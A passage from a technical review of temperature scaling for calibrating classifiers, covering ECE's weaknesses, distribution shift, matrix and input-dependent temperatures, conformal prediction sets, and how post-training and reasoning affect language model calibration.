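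They split NLL into calibration loss and refinement loss, the part that comes from failing to tell classes apart. They prove that refinement loss equals the lowest loss that any function of the classifier's predictions could reach. Calibration loss is the amount by which the best such function would reduce the loss. So only refinement loss has to be low when training ends, because one can remove calibration loss later.

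A case with two equally common classes shows how the two can separate. Let z be the gap between the two logits. Suppose z follows a normal distribution with mean m for inputs from the first class and −m for inputs from the second, with standard deviation s for both. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds of the first class are

2mz / s²

The classifier reports log-odds of z, so dividing by T = s²/(2m) corrects every prediction exactly. The error rate depends only on the ratio m/s. Doubling all the logits doubles both m and s, which leaves the error rate alone and doubles the T that the network needs. Training can therefore raise m/s, which is an improvement, and at the same time inflate the logits far beyond what the accuracy justifies. Two epochs of an imaginary training run might look like this:

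| | m | s | Error | Best T | NLL at T = 1 | NLL at best T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier epoch | 2 | 2 | 15.9% | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Later epoch | 7.2 | 6 | 11.5% | 2.5 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

Ordinary early stopping chooses the earlier epoch because its loss is lower (0.36 against 0.39), and temperature scaling then has nothing to correct. But the later epoch has lower error and, after scaling, lower NLL. Berta and colleagues recommend fitting T after every epoch and keeping the epoch with the lowest validation NLL after scaling. The conflict also occurs outside deep networks. They show that in regularised logistic regression with many inputs, the regularisation strength that minimises calibration loss generally differs from the one that minimises refinement loss.

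They tested the rule on two image networks and three datasets, with ten training runs for each pairing, and applied temperature scaling to every final model. On CIFAR-100, the new rule lowered the test NLL of an 18-layer ResNet from 1.015 to 0.983 and that of a wider network from 0.798 to 0.771, with little change in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet's NLL fell from 0.161 to 0.154 and its accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.1%. On SVHN, the ResNet's results were nearly the same under both rules. Where NLL improved, the gains were a modest 3% or 4%, but the rule adds only a quick one-parameter fit per epoch. In a test on tables of numerical and categorical data, the rule also helped on most of the larger datasets, while results on the small ones were noisier.

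Berta and colleagues link overconfidence to repeated passes over the same training data. Large models trained with only one pass over their data have less opportunity to overfit it and are often roughly calibrated. Fine-tuning such a model on a small dataset usually takes several passes, and miscalibration tends to come back.

### Newer image models

The 2017 figures describe convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) compared newer image classifiers and found that higher accuracy no longer went together with worse calibration. The most recent models, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. They included the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence, and MLP-Mixer, which also works on patches. Both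 were well calibrated before and after temperature scaling.

That pattern did not last either. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six networks on ImageNet, using 10% of its validation images to fit the calibration and the other 90% to measure it. Three newer models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from the early 2020s, was right on 86.2% of images and had an ECE of 9.4%, so if it was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 77%. ViT was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 3.8%.

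Temperature scaling can also correct underconfidence, with T below 1. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% and ViT's to 2.1%. It had little effect on the Swin Transformer, another of the older models, and Hekler and colleagues don't know why. They also didn't isolate the cause of the underconfidence, but they list architecture, large-scale pretraining, data augmentation and regularisation as candidates. Label smoothing, a common form of regularisation, would directly cause underconfidence. It replaces the training target of 1 for the true class with a lower number such as 0.9, so a network that learned its targets perfectly would assign 90% confidence to images it always classifies correctly.

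Two 2026 studies of medical images also found underconfidence. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reported an average fitted T of 0.62 for two networks that classify brain scans. *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) tested three networks on images of cervical cells and also fitted temperatures below 1.

| Images | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
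|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet | ViT | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Brain scans | ViT-B/16 | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Brain scans | ResNet-50 | 7.2% | 1.6% |
| Cervical cells | Swin-Tiny | 7.3% | 0.4% |
| Cervical cells | TinyViT-5M | 8.5% | 0.8% |
| Cervical cells | DenseNet121 | 8.3% | 1.3% |

The raw errors are about as large as most of those in 2017, but the models are now underconfident instead of overconfident. Architecture alone can't explain the change, because ResNets and DenseNets appear on both lists. Training and fine-tuning probably matter more. We also can't assume that every current model is underconfident, because Hekler and colleagues found that results from ImageNet carried over poorly to four sets of medical images. Convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than transformers on those images, and calibration methods helped much less on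 three of the four sets than on the fourth.

A temperature below 1 raises the confidence of every prediction, including the wrong ones. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models* (2026) fitted temperatures between 0.75 and 0.82 for two networks that look for signs of lung disease in chest X-rays. At T = 0.75, a wrong diagnosis with 85% confidence becomes a wrong diagnosis with 91% confidence. On X-rays from a second dataset, ECE improved in some cases and not in others, while confidence in wrong predictions rose consistently. This increase matters to a hospital that sends only low-confidence cases to a doctor, but ECE doesn't measure it.

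### How far can ECE be trusted?

Almost all of these comparisons use ECE, which has several weaknesses as an estimate. Minderer and colleagues discuss two that bias it in opposite directions.

The first bias makes ECE too low because opposite errors in the same bin cancel, as they did when the two bins of ten predictions were merged. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* cites a finding by Kumar and colleagues that binning tends to hide miscalibration for this reason.

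The second bias makes ECE too high. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 and they all fall in one bin, the number correct will vary around 80 with a standard deviation of 4, so the bin's accuracy will typically miss 0.80 by about three percentage points. ECE uses the absolute size of each miss, so misses in different bins can't cancel. Narrower bins also hold fewer predictions, which makes each miss larger. If 10,000 predictions from a perfectly calibrated classifier are spread evenly over 15 bins, the expected ECE is about 1.2%. Real predictions tend to bunch at high confidence, which lowers this figure somewhat. Even so, the 1.26% that Guo and colleagues report for the scaled ResNet on CIFAR-100 is not far from what perfect calibration would give on a test set of that size, so a method that reached 1.0% would not clearly be better.

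One bias shrinks and the other grows as bins get narrower, so the number of bins can determine the result of a comparison. Minderer and colleagues found a trend across models that changed sign when they changed the number of bins. Studies also place their bins differently. In 2017, Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, whereas in 2025 Hekler and colleagues used bins with equal numbers of predictions, so small differences between their figures mean little.

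The maximum calibration error, which is the error in the worst bin rather than the average across bins, is even more fragile. On the film reviews with fine-grained sentiment labels, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 6.7% to 2.6%, but the maximum error rose from 28% to 45%. Guo and colleagues warn that the maximum is very sensitive to the bins and poorly suited to small test sets.

Other problems would remain even with unlimited data. ECE has no sign, so we can't tell from the 9.4% for ConvNeXt and the 16.5% for the ResNet on CIFAR-100 that one network needs sharpening and the other softening. Chiron and colleagues drop the absolute value to get a signed version. They argue that miscalibration usually has the same direction across bins, so little of it cancels when the bins are averaged.

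In its usual form, ECE also uses only the probability of the top class. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for toad on each of a group of photographs, of which 70% show cats, 10% dogs and 20% toads. Its ECE is 0, even though its probabilities for dogs and toads are swapped. The swap raises the NLL from 0.80 to 0.87. No temperature can fix this, because temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes.

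Finally, a method can lower ECE while making the classifier worse, so ECE alone is not enough to judge it. Histogram binning replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin on the calibration set. Applied class by class to the ResNet-152 on ImageNet, it reduced ECE from 5.5% to 4.4% but raised the error rate from 22% to 48% and the NLL from 0.90 to 1.45.

### Temperature scaling under better metrics

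*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compares a proper score before and after calibration, which avoids having to estimate calibration error. A function applied to a classifier's predictions can't add information about the input, so it can't reduce refinement loss. Any improvement in the score must therefore come from better calibration. Throwing information away, as histogram binning can, makes the score worse. The paper uses the Brier score because a single confident mistake can make NLL infinite.

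They ran dozens of calibration methods on nearly 2,000 pairings of a model and a dataset, and counted how often each method beat the others, treating the uncalibrated predictions as one of the methods. On image classifiers, the uncalibrated predictions won fewer than 20% of their comparisons, both with two classes and with many, so most methods helped. On the largest collection of two-class tabular datasets, the uncalibrated predictions won about half, and the best method won only about 60%. Most of those models were decision trees and other classical models, and there was little consistent miscalibration to remove.

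The benefit of calibrating image classifiers therefore doesn't depend on using ECE to measure it. Temperature scaling was not the best method in *CalArena*, but two far more flexible methods barely improved on it.

NLL also fell in all 19 of the 2017 pairings, including Reuters. This was not guaranteed, because Guo and colleagues fitted T by minimising NLL on validation data, and a poor fit could have raised NLL on the test set. In *From Text Decisions to Pixels* (2026), calibrating a classifier built on the pretrained image model DINOv2 made both NLL and ECE slightly worse on photographs of pets. In two other cases, one on CIFAR-10 and one on satellite images, NLL improved while ECE got worse. When the two disagree by a small amount, NLL deserves more weight because it is a proper score and needs no bins.

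Miscalibration can look like a smaller problem when measured by NLL instead of ECE. Temperature scaling removed 92% of the ResNet-110's ECE on CIFAR-100 and 30% of its NLL, a large gain by either measure. For the ResNet-152 on ImageNet, it removed two thirds of the ECE but only about 3% of the NLL. One temperature could not remove the other 97%, most of which probably came from images that the network couldn't tell apart.

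## When is one temperature not enough?

Even the best-fitting single temperature can leave every input miscalibrated. Suppose a two-class classifier reports 85% confidence on every photograph, and half the photographs come from a night camera and half from a daytime camera.

| Photographs | Confidence | Accuracy | T that would correct them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.58 |
| Day | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
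| All | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Over all photographs, confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is 0 and the fitted T is exactly 1. But the classifier is ten points overconfident on night photographs and ten points underconfident on daytime ones. Using a separate temperature for each group would lower the average NLL from 0.42 to 0.38.

No function of the logits could make that improvement, because the logits are the same in both halves. The correction has to use something else about the input, such as which camera took the photograph. Grouping loss is the statistical term for the loss that comes from giving the same output to inputs with different true probabilities. Berta and colleagues count it as part of refinement loss.

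Sometimes the logits do contain the missing information. The classifier might be 95% confident on half its inputs and right on 80% of them, and 60% confident on the other half and right on 75%. Mean confidence and accuracy are again equal, at 77.5%. Minimising NLL gives T = 1.9, which changes the two confidences to 83% and 55%. The overconfident half is now close to calibrated, but the underconfident half is worse than before, because a single T must either soften every prediction or sharpen every prediction. A more flexible function of the logits could map 95% to 80% and 60% to 75%.

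### When the inputs change

If the share of night photographs rises from 50% to 80%, the first classifier's accuracy falls to 79% while its confidence stays at 85%. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it is later used on. Temperature scaling assumes no such shift between the calibration data and later inputs. T is fitted to the average relation between logits and labels in the calibration set, and the new inputs have no labels to show that this relation has changed.

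Shift can also change accuracy within a group. The classifier that was 95% confident and 80% accurate needed T = 2.1 to lower its confidence to 80%. If fog reduces its accuracy to 60% without changing its logits, its scaled confidence will still be 80%.

*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues as finding that models are much less calibrated under shift. Yu and colleagues also show that an average can hide the problem. They used ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. With the clean images, that makes 76 domains. They fitted one temperature for a ResNet-50 on data pooled from all the domains. The network looked well calibrated on the pooled data, but its ECE was much worse on individual domains. The calibration data included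 every domain, so this is a mild form of shift.

Their remedy is to predict a temperature for each input:

1. Fit a separate T on labelled examples from each domain.
2. Take the network's last-layer features for each example, and label them with the T of the example's domain.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts T from the features.
4. For a new input, compute the features, predict T, and divide the logits by it.

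The new input doesn't need a domain label. Yu and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-C, on microscope images of cells from different experiments, and on landmark photographs from different users. The table gives the average ECE per domain, both for domains used for calibration and for new ones.

| Data and network | Domains | No scaling | One T | Predicted T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | Seen | 7.4% | 5.8% | 3.8% |
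| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | New | 6.9% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| Cells, DenseNet-121 | Seen | 32.4% | 8.9% | 2.9% |
| Cells, DenseNet-121 | New | 24.5% | 13.1% | 5.4% |
| Landmarks, ResNet-50 | Seen | 12.6% | 11.6% | 9.9% |
| Landmarks, ResNet-50 | New | 11.4% | 10.8% | 9.8% |

A single temperature still helped in most cases under shift, but it left large errors on the cell images. Predicted temperatures did better throughout, though the difference was tiny for a Vision Transformer on new ImageNet-C domains (3.9% against 4.0%). Some landmark domains may have as few as 300 photographs, so part of their remaining 10% error probably comes from the upward bias of ECE on small samples. Predicting temperatures also requires labelled data from several domains, and Yu and colleagues expect it to work when a new domain resembles one or more of the old ones. It does not protect against inputs unlike any in the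 calibration data.

### When one temperature is exactly right

Even without shift, a single T is exactly right only under special conditions. The earlier example met these conditions, with a logit gap that was normal in both classes and had opposite means and equal standard deviations. Berta and colleagues prove that a single T is also exactly right for any linear two-class classifier that does better than chance, if the classes are equally common and the inputs in each class are normally distributed, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix.

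The proof separates the direction of the classifier's weight vector, which determines the refinement loss, from its length, which sets the confidence. For any direction that classifies better than chance, exactly one length makes the classifier calibrated, and dividing the logits by T changes only the length.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, work out what happens without these conditions. Let z be the gap between the two logits. Suppose z is normal with mean m₊ and standard deviation s₊ in the positive class, and with mean m₋ and standard deviation s₋ in the negative class. The classes have frequencies π₊ and π₋. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds of the positive class are az² + bz + c, where

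a = 1/(2s₋²) − 1/(2s₊²)

b = m₊/s₊² − m₋/s₋²

c = ln(π₊s₋ / π₋s₊) + m₋²/(2s₋²) − m₊²/(2s₊²)

Temperature scaling can only produce log-odds of z/T, so it is exact when a and c are both 0 and b is positive. The coefficient a is 0 only if the two standard deviations are equal, in which case the correction has the form of Platt's method, with c as its intercept.

If the standard deviations differ, the correction has to be quadratic. Suppose the classes are equally common, with m₊ = 2, s₊ = 1, m₋ = −2 and s₋ = 2. The true log-odds are −0.375z² + 2.5z − 0.81. At z = 0, the true probability of the positive class is 0.31, but temperature scaling gives 0.5 at every T. The true probability rises to 0.94 at z = 2 but falls to 0.67 at z = 6, because a score that high is so rare in the narrow positive class that the example could plausibly belong to the wide negative class. Temperature scaling would instead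 give a higher probability at z = 6 than at z = 2.

Many pairs of distributions besides normal ones also give log-odds that are linear in z. On real data, the benefit of adding an intercept or a quadratic term depends on how far the true curve departs from a straight line through the origin. Berta and colleagues fitted these alternatives to predictions from seven kinds of model, mostly tree-based, on 104 two-class tabular datasets. Temperature scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.0018 on average, adding an intercept lowered it by 0.0026, and adding the quadratic term lowered it by 0.0034. Only the quadratic version beat every other method on NLL by a statistically significant margin. The differences were small, and with few calibration examples the three methods performed about equally.

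With more than two classes, the same argument leads to matrix scaling if all classes have the same covariance. If they don't, the exact correction for K classes adds quadratic terms and has K³ + K² + K parameters, or about a million for 100 classes. Berta and colleagues didn't try to fit it.

### Overlapping classes

*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) proves that temperature scaling can fail badly even when T is chosen with full knowledge of the true class probabilities.

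Their theorem concerns problems with many classes of roughly equal size, where a constant fraction of the classes overlap with a few others, so that some inputs could belong to either class. The network must fit its training set confidently, with the given label's logit exceeding every other logit by more than ln K on every training example. The other logits must stay within a constant distance of one another, and the label's logit must change little near many of the training examples in the overlap. If each overlapping class shares at least a fraction 1 − α of its inputs with another, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is at least proportional to (1 − α − 1/K) ln K, even at the best T.

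Suppose a network has 100 classes, and half of a set of inputs are wolves and half are huskies. Near a training image labelled "wolf", the network gives wolf a high logit and the other 99 classes equal low ones. Raising T lowers the probability of wolf but shares the difference equally among the other classes, so husky gains no more than toaster. The best T gives wolf 50% and every other class about 0.5%, including husky, which should also have 50%.

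| Prediction | Wolf | Husky | Expected NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Network at the best T | 0.50 | 0.005 | 2.99 |
| Equal probability for all classes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

In this example, the scaled network's loss exceeds that of the true probabilities by ½ ln(K − 1), which grows without limit as classes are added. Chidambaram and Ge describe the scaled network as asymptotically no better than random, because the loss of a uniform guess also grows in proportion to ln K. In this example, though, the network is still clearly better than a uniform guess. It predicts wolf with 50% confidence and is right half the time, so its ECE is 0, and this usual metric would not reveal the failure.

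The weakest assumption is that the rival class doesn't stand out from the rest. A network that gave husky a much higher logit than toaster could divide the probability sensibly at a moderate T. Hinton and colleagues' example of a handwritten 2, which is given a far higher probability of being a 3 than a 7, suggests that networks often do this. To support their assumptions, Chidambaram and Ge report that an image network trained on CIFAR-100 had an average top logit of 18.6 and an average second logit of 5.5. These averages confirm the large gap between the top two logits, but they don't show that the remaining logits are close together.

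They propose changing the training instead. Mixup trains a network on blends of two examples, with the labels blended in the same proportions. A blend of a wolf and a husky has a target split between those two classes, so the network learns which alternatives are plausible. They prove that a version of Mixup that blends more than two points keeps the error bounded, regardless of the number of classes or how much they overlap. The proof requires other conditions, including wide spacing between classes that don't overlap.

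Chidambaram and Ge's experiments are less convincing than their theorem. They trained a network on two overlapping normal distributions in 300 dimensions. At the greatest overlap, the NLL was 4.30 after temperature scaling and 0.82 with Mixup. Giving both classes a probability of one half has an NLL of only 0.69, and any two-class classifier can get close to that by raising T, so the search for T must have stopped far from the best value. The cause is probably a convergence problem that Berta and colleagues later found in the implementation by Guo and colleagues, which Chidambaram and Ge followed. The problem has since been fixed. The same doubt applies to their test on CIFAR-10 with half the training labels flipped, where the NLL after scaling was 5.95 and a uniform guess would score 2.30. These tests therefore don't show how well temperature scaling works on overlapping classes when T is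 fitted properly.

### Vector, matrix and Dirichlet scaling

If one temperature is not enough, vector scaling can fit a separate multiplier and offset for each class. Matrix scaling lets every new logit depend on all the old ones, so a higher logit for "husky" can raise the one for "wolf". Silva Filho and colleagues compare it to adding another fully connected layer to the network. Kull and colleagues introduced Dirichlet calibration in 2019, which they derived by assuming that the classifier's probability vectors follow a Dirichlet distribution within each class. It has the same form as matrix scaling but acts on log-probabilities instead of logits.

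Guo and colleagues tested the first two methods in 2017. These are their results for the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, with 5,000 calibration images.

| Method | Parameters | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.53% |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1.26% |
| Vector scaling | 200 | 1.32% |
| Matrix scaling | 10,100 | 25.49% |

Matrix scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, so it can always fit the calibration set at least as well. But it had about two parameters for every calibration image, so it overfitted and did worse on new images than no calibration at all. It also overfitted on images of 200 bird species, raising ECE from 9.2% to 21.1%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and needs only 110 parameters, matrix scaling lowered ECE from 4.6% to 1.0%. On ImageNet, where it would need about a million parameters, it failed to converge.

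Vector scaling gained nothing for a different reason. Its fitted multipliers were nearly identical across classes, so its solution was almost the same as temperature scaling's. Guo and colleagues concluded that network miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional".

Berta and colleagues reply that matrix scaling needs better regularisation. Their version starts with temperature scaling, which puts the logits of every classifier on a comparable scale. It then fits a matrix, with penalties for departing from the identity matrix. The diagonal entries, the off-diagonal entries and the offsets have separate penalties. Each penalty is stronger for a larger group of parameters and weaker for a larger calibration set, so with little data the method stays close to a single temperature.

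They compared the methods on stored logits from several image networks. The table shows the change in test NLL, where a negative number is an improvement.

| Data and network | Temperature | Plain matrix | Dirichlet | Regularised matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | −0.149 | −0.146 | −0.149 | −0.155 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | −0.602 | +35.361 | +0.400 | −0.608 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet-5 | −0.134 | +8.204 | +0.166 | −0.273 |

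The regularised matrix avoids the collapse and doubles the improvement for LeNet-5. For the ResNet, almost all the gain comes from the temperature, which agrees with what Guo and colleagues found. On ImageNet, a regularised form of vector scaling improved the NLL of a ResNet-152 by 0.049, compared with 0.047 for temperature scaling.

The case for flexibility is stronger on tabular data. Across 65 multi-class datasets, the regularised matrix was significantly better than every other method, while temperature scaling was not significantly different from no calibration. But two of Berta and colleagues' choices favoured the regularised matrix. They chose its penalties using about half of those 65 datasets, and they ran Dirichlet calibration with one fixed penalty, although its inventors recommend tuning the penalty for each dataset. The first choice doesn't affect the CIFAR results, but those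 results do show that a fixed penalty can be too weak when there are 100 classes.

### Temperatures that depend on the input

Letting T vary between inputs also makes temperature scaling more flexible. Each input still has a single positive temperature, so its predicted class can't change, whereas matrix scaling can change it. Mattei and Loureiro cite several methods in which a neural network outputs the temperature, as well as mixtures of temperature-scaled models. One such mixture, ensemble temperature scaling, averages the scaled prediction, the original prediction and a uniform distribution, with fitted weights. The uniform distribution keeps every class's probability away from zero, which limits the loss from a confident mistake.

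Graph neural networks are a good test of varying the temperature. They classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, using each node's own features and those of its neighbours. Usually only a few nodes have labels. Unlike the image networks of 2017, graph networks tend to be underconfident, but the error in their confidence differs between nodes. It depends on how far a node is from a labelled one, how its confidence compares with its neighbours' confidence, and whether its neighbours have similar predictions.

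Huang (2026), in *Interpretable structural temperature scaling for calibrating graph neural networks and point-cloud segmentation*, computes each node's temperature by applying a linear formula to 11 such descriptors, then a function that keeps the result positive. A penalty pulls the 11 weights towards zero, and when they are all zero, every node gets the same temperature. Cross-validation on the calibration set determines the strength of the penalty.

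The table gives test NLL for one type of graph network on Cora, a citation graph with 134 calibration nodes, and Amazon Computers, a product graph. CaGCN is an earlier method that trains a second graph network to output the temperatures.

| Method | Cora | Amazon Computers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.629 | 0.428 |
| One temperature | 0.564 | 0.428 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.559 | 0.405 |
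| Huang's method | 0.558 | 0.385 |
| CaGCN | 0.654 | 0.432 |

On Amazon Computers, a single temperature did not improve the NLL, but a separate temperature for each node lowered it by 10%. The network needed different corrections in different parts of the graph, as with the two cameras. The fitted formula softened predictions at nodes where the network was more confident than at their neighbours, or that were at least three links from a labelled node, and it sharpened many of the most uncertain predictions. On Cora, a single temperature gave most of the available gain. CaGCN gave worse results than no calibration on both graphs, probably because it has too many parameters for such small calibration sets.

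Across seven graphs and two types of network, Huang's method lowered NLL by 1.8% relative to a single temperature. Setting the temperature from the entropy of a node's own prediction lowered it by 0.7%, and setting it from the logits lowered it by 0.4%, so most of the benefit came from information about the graph that isn't in the node's output. In more than half of the runs, cross-validation chose the strongest penalty, which made the temperature almost constant. Huang then tested the method, without further changes, on four new graphs. It had the best average rank on NLL but ranked about eighth of 13 on ECE. The extra parameters help only when the calibration set has roughly 100 nodes or more.

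Huang also adapted the method to a network that labels the points in a three-dimensional scan. The adapted method again improved NLL and the Brier score, including under simulated sensor degradation, which is some evidence that local temperatures can help when inputs change.

### Conformal prediction sets

Some users want a list of plausible classes instead of a probability. Conformal prediction produces a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 90%. In its simplest form, one records the probability the classifier gave to the true class for each example in a held-out set, then finds the highest threshold that at least 90% of these probabilities reach. For a new input, the predicted set contains every class whose probability reaches the threshold.

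The 90% guarantee holds at any temperature, provided T is chosen without using the examples that set the threshold. Because changing T also changes the threshold, the probabilities don't need to be calibrated. The guarantee requires those examples and the new inputs to come from the same distribution, so a shift between them can break it. With two classes, T doesn't affect the prediction sets, because the probability of a class depends only on the gap between the two logits, and scaling keeps these gaps in the same order.

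With more classes, T can change the sets a great deal. Suppose there are ten classes and two equally common kinds of input. On the first kind, the top class has logit 4, the runner-up has logit 0 and the other eight have logit −20. On the second kind, the top class has logit 3 and the other nine have logit 0. The top class is right 85% of the time on both kinds. When it is wrong, the true class is the runner-up on the first kind of input and can be any of the other nine on the second.

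| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the rival, first kind | 0.018 | 0.119 |
| Probability of each alternative, second kind | 0.034 | 0.074 |
| Set size, first kind | 1 | 2 |
| Set size, second kind | 10 | 1 |
| Coverage, first kind | 85% | 100% |
| Coverage, second kind | 100% | 85% |
| Average set size | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Overall coverage | 92.5% | 92.5% |

The top classes alone cover 85% of inputs, so the threshold has to fall until it admits some alternatives. It admits the nine alternatives first at T = 1 and the single rival first at T = 2. Both temperatures meet the 90% target, but the average set is almost four times as large at T = 1 as at T = 2. The guarantee applies only to the average over all inputs, so the temperature also determines which kind of input gets less than 90% coverage.

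Other conformal methods add classes in order of probability until their total passes a threshold. Temperature affects both those totals and the order across inputs, so its effect on set size depends on the method and the data. The T that minimises NLL may not give the smallest sets or the most even coverage. Mattei and Loureiro cite Dabah and Tirer (2025), on how temperature scaling interacts with conformal prediction, as one of the few theoretical studies of temperature scaling.

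## Does temperature scaling calibrate language models?

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, the words and pieces of words in its vocabulary. It assigns every token a probability given the text so far. The program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Most users know temperature as a setting that divides the logits before each draw, so that a higher T makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn.

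People set this decoding temperature by hand, based on how varied they want the text to be. For calibration, T is fitted to labelled data, and the two values can be far apart. The decoding temperature is also a crude control. Mattei and Loureiro cite a 2024 study by Peeperkorn and colleagues that found only a very weak correlation between temperature and creativity. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) found that most models' share of valid outputs held steady up to T = 1.5 and then fell sharply. At T = 3, no more than 30% of any model's outputs were valid.

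### Calibrated tokens and calibrated answers

A model is calibrated on the next token if tokens it gives a probability of 0.8 turn up 80% of the time. This is enough for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one letter. Confidence is harder to measure on open questions because many sentences can express the same answer. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.2 and "The capital of France is Paris" 0.1, its confidence in Paris is the sum, 0.8.

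*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measures this second kind of confidence by sampling 50 responses to a question at T = 1 and reducing each to a short answer. The most common answer is the prediction, and its share of the 50 answers is the confidence.

Over 650 evaluations tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia, difficult factual questions, school mathematics and competition mathematics. Nearly all the base models, which have only learned to predict the next token of existing text, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Small base models were as well calibrated as large ones.

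Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation starts from the training loss. Suppose a base model gives its top answer 70% probability on some set of questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. The model could lower its cross-entropy by moving probability away from every phrasing of that answer. They prove that a model is calibrated on answers exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss. They conjecture that pretraining finds such adjustments when they are easy to learn, and that learning them requires the model to predict from the question alone how often it will give each answer. To test this, they trained small add-ons to make that prediction for Qwen2.5 models. Where the add-on succeeded, the model was usually well calibrated.

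They attribute the poorer calibration of many image classifiers to training past the point where held-out loss starts to rise, which language model developers avoid.

### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example responses, still minimising cross-entropy. They may then apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, or reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct.

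If a model receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is highest when it always gives the answer most likely to be right, so the reward is not a proper score. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that training with this reward can put most of a model's probability on single outputs, and that it encourages guessing.

Researchers noticed early that post-training can harm calibration, and later papers often cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 for this. More recent papers report results for each stage of training. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, tested three successive versions of Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions. ECE was 14.9% after fine-tuning on examples, 25.1% after DPO and 25.2% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On a similar series of models,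 *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reported 63 confident errors before any fine-tuning, 258 after fine-tuning on examples and 621 after DPO.

These versions differ in their training data as well as their training method. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data. Fine-tuning on examples gave well-calibrated confidence, and both DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. Training with cross-entropy therefore seems to preserve calibration on data like the training data, but the Llama results show that it doesn't guarantee it on other questions.

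Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, disturbs calibration in another way. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident when they reasoned through mathematics problems. On school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of the samples. The model can't predict from the question which answer its reasoning will reach, so the condition for calibration fails. Models with further training, when they reasoned, were also underconfident on school problems but were overconfident on competition problems.

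The effect of reasoning on calibration depends on how one measures confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Reasoning usually worsened the calibration of token probabilities, in one case raising ECE from 0.05 to 0.20, probably because an answer follows almost automatically from the reasoning before it, even when that reasoning is wrong. Agreement among sampled answers became better calibrated in all 16 comparisons. This improvement is consistent with the result for base models, since those were well calibrated before they reasoned and several of the image models were not.

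### Predicting a temperature for each task

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a single temperature, T = 2.5, largely fixed the calibration of a model trained with human feedback, on several different tests. The paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that no temperature can correct.

People also use language models on new tasks for which they have no labels. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, predict T from the questions alone:

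1. Collect labelled questions from many tasks.
2. Pass each question through the language model and take its last-layer features.
3. Train a small network to turn each question's features into a temperature, and average these over the task. The training minimises the NLL of the correct answers at that average, with a mild penalty that discourages extreme values.
4. For a new task, average the predicted temperatures over its unlabelled questions.

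They tested the method on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, holding out each subject in turn. These are the average results for Llama 2 Chat 7B.

| Temperature | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.260 | 1.760 |
| One T fitted on the other 56 subjects | 0.119 | 1.253 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 | 1.220 |
| T fitted on the subject's own labels | 0.062 | 1.205 |

One T borrowed from other subjects gives 91% of the NLL improvement that the subject's own labels would give, and Thermometer gives 97%. On 23 more varied tasks, Thermometer was not clearly better than one borrowed T. Thermometer is most useful when labels are scarce, and it beat a directly fitted T when a subject had fewer than 30 labelled questions. Temperatures predicted for the 7B model also improved the calibration of the 70B model.

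For open questions, Shen and colleagues show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and calibrate the probability of the token "Yes". On six such question sets, Thermometer lowered the average ECE from 0.127 to 0.065, while a single T fitted on other tasks lowered it to 0.071.

### A temperature for each token

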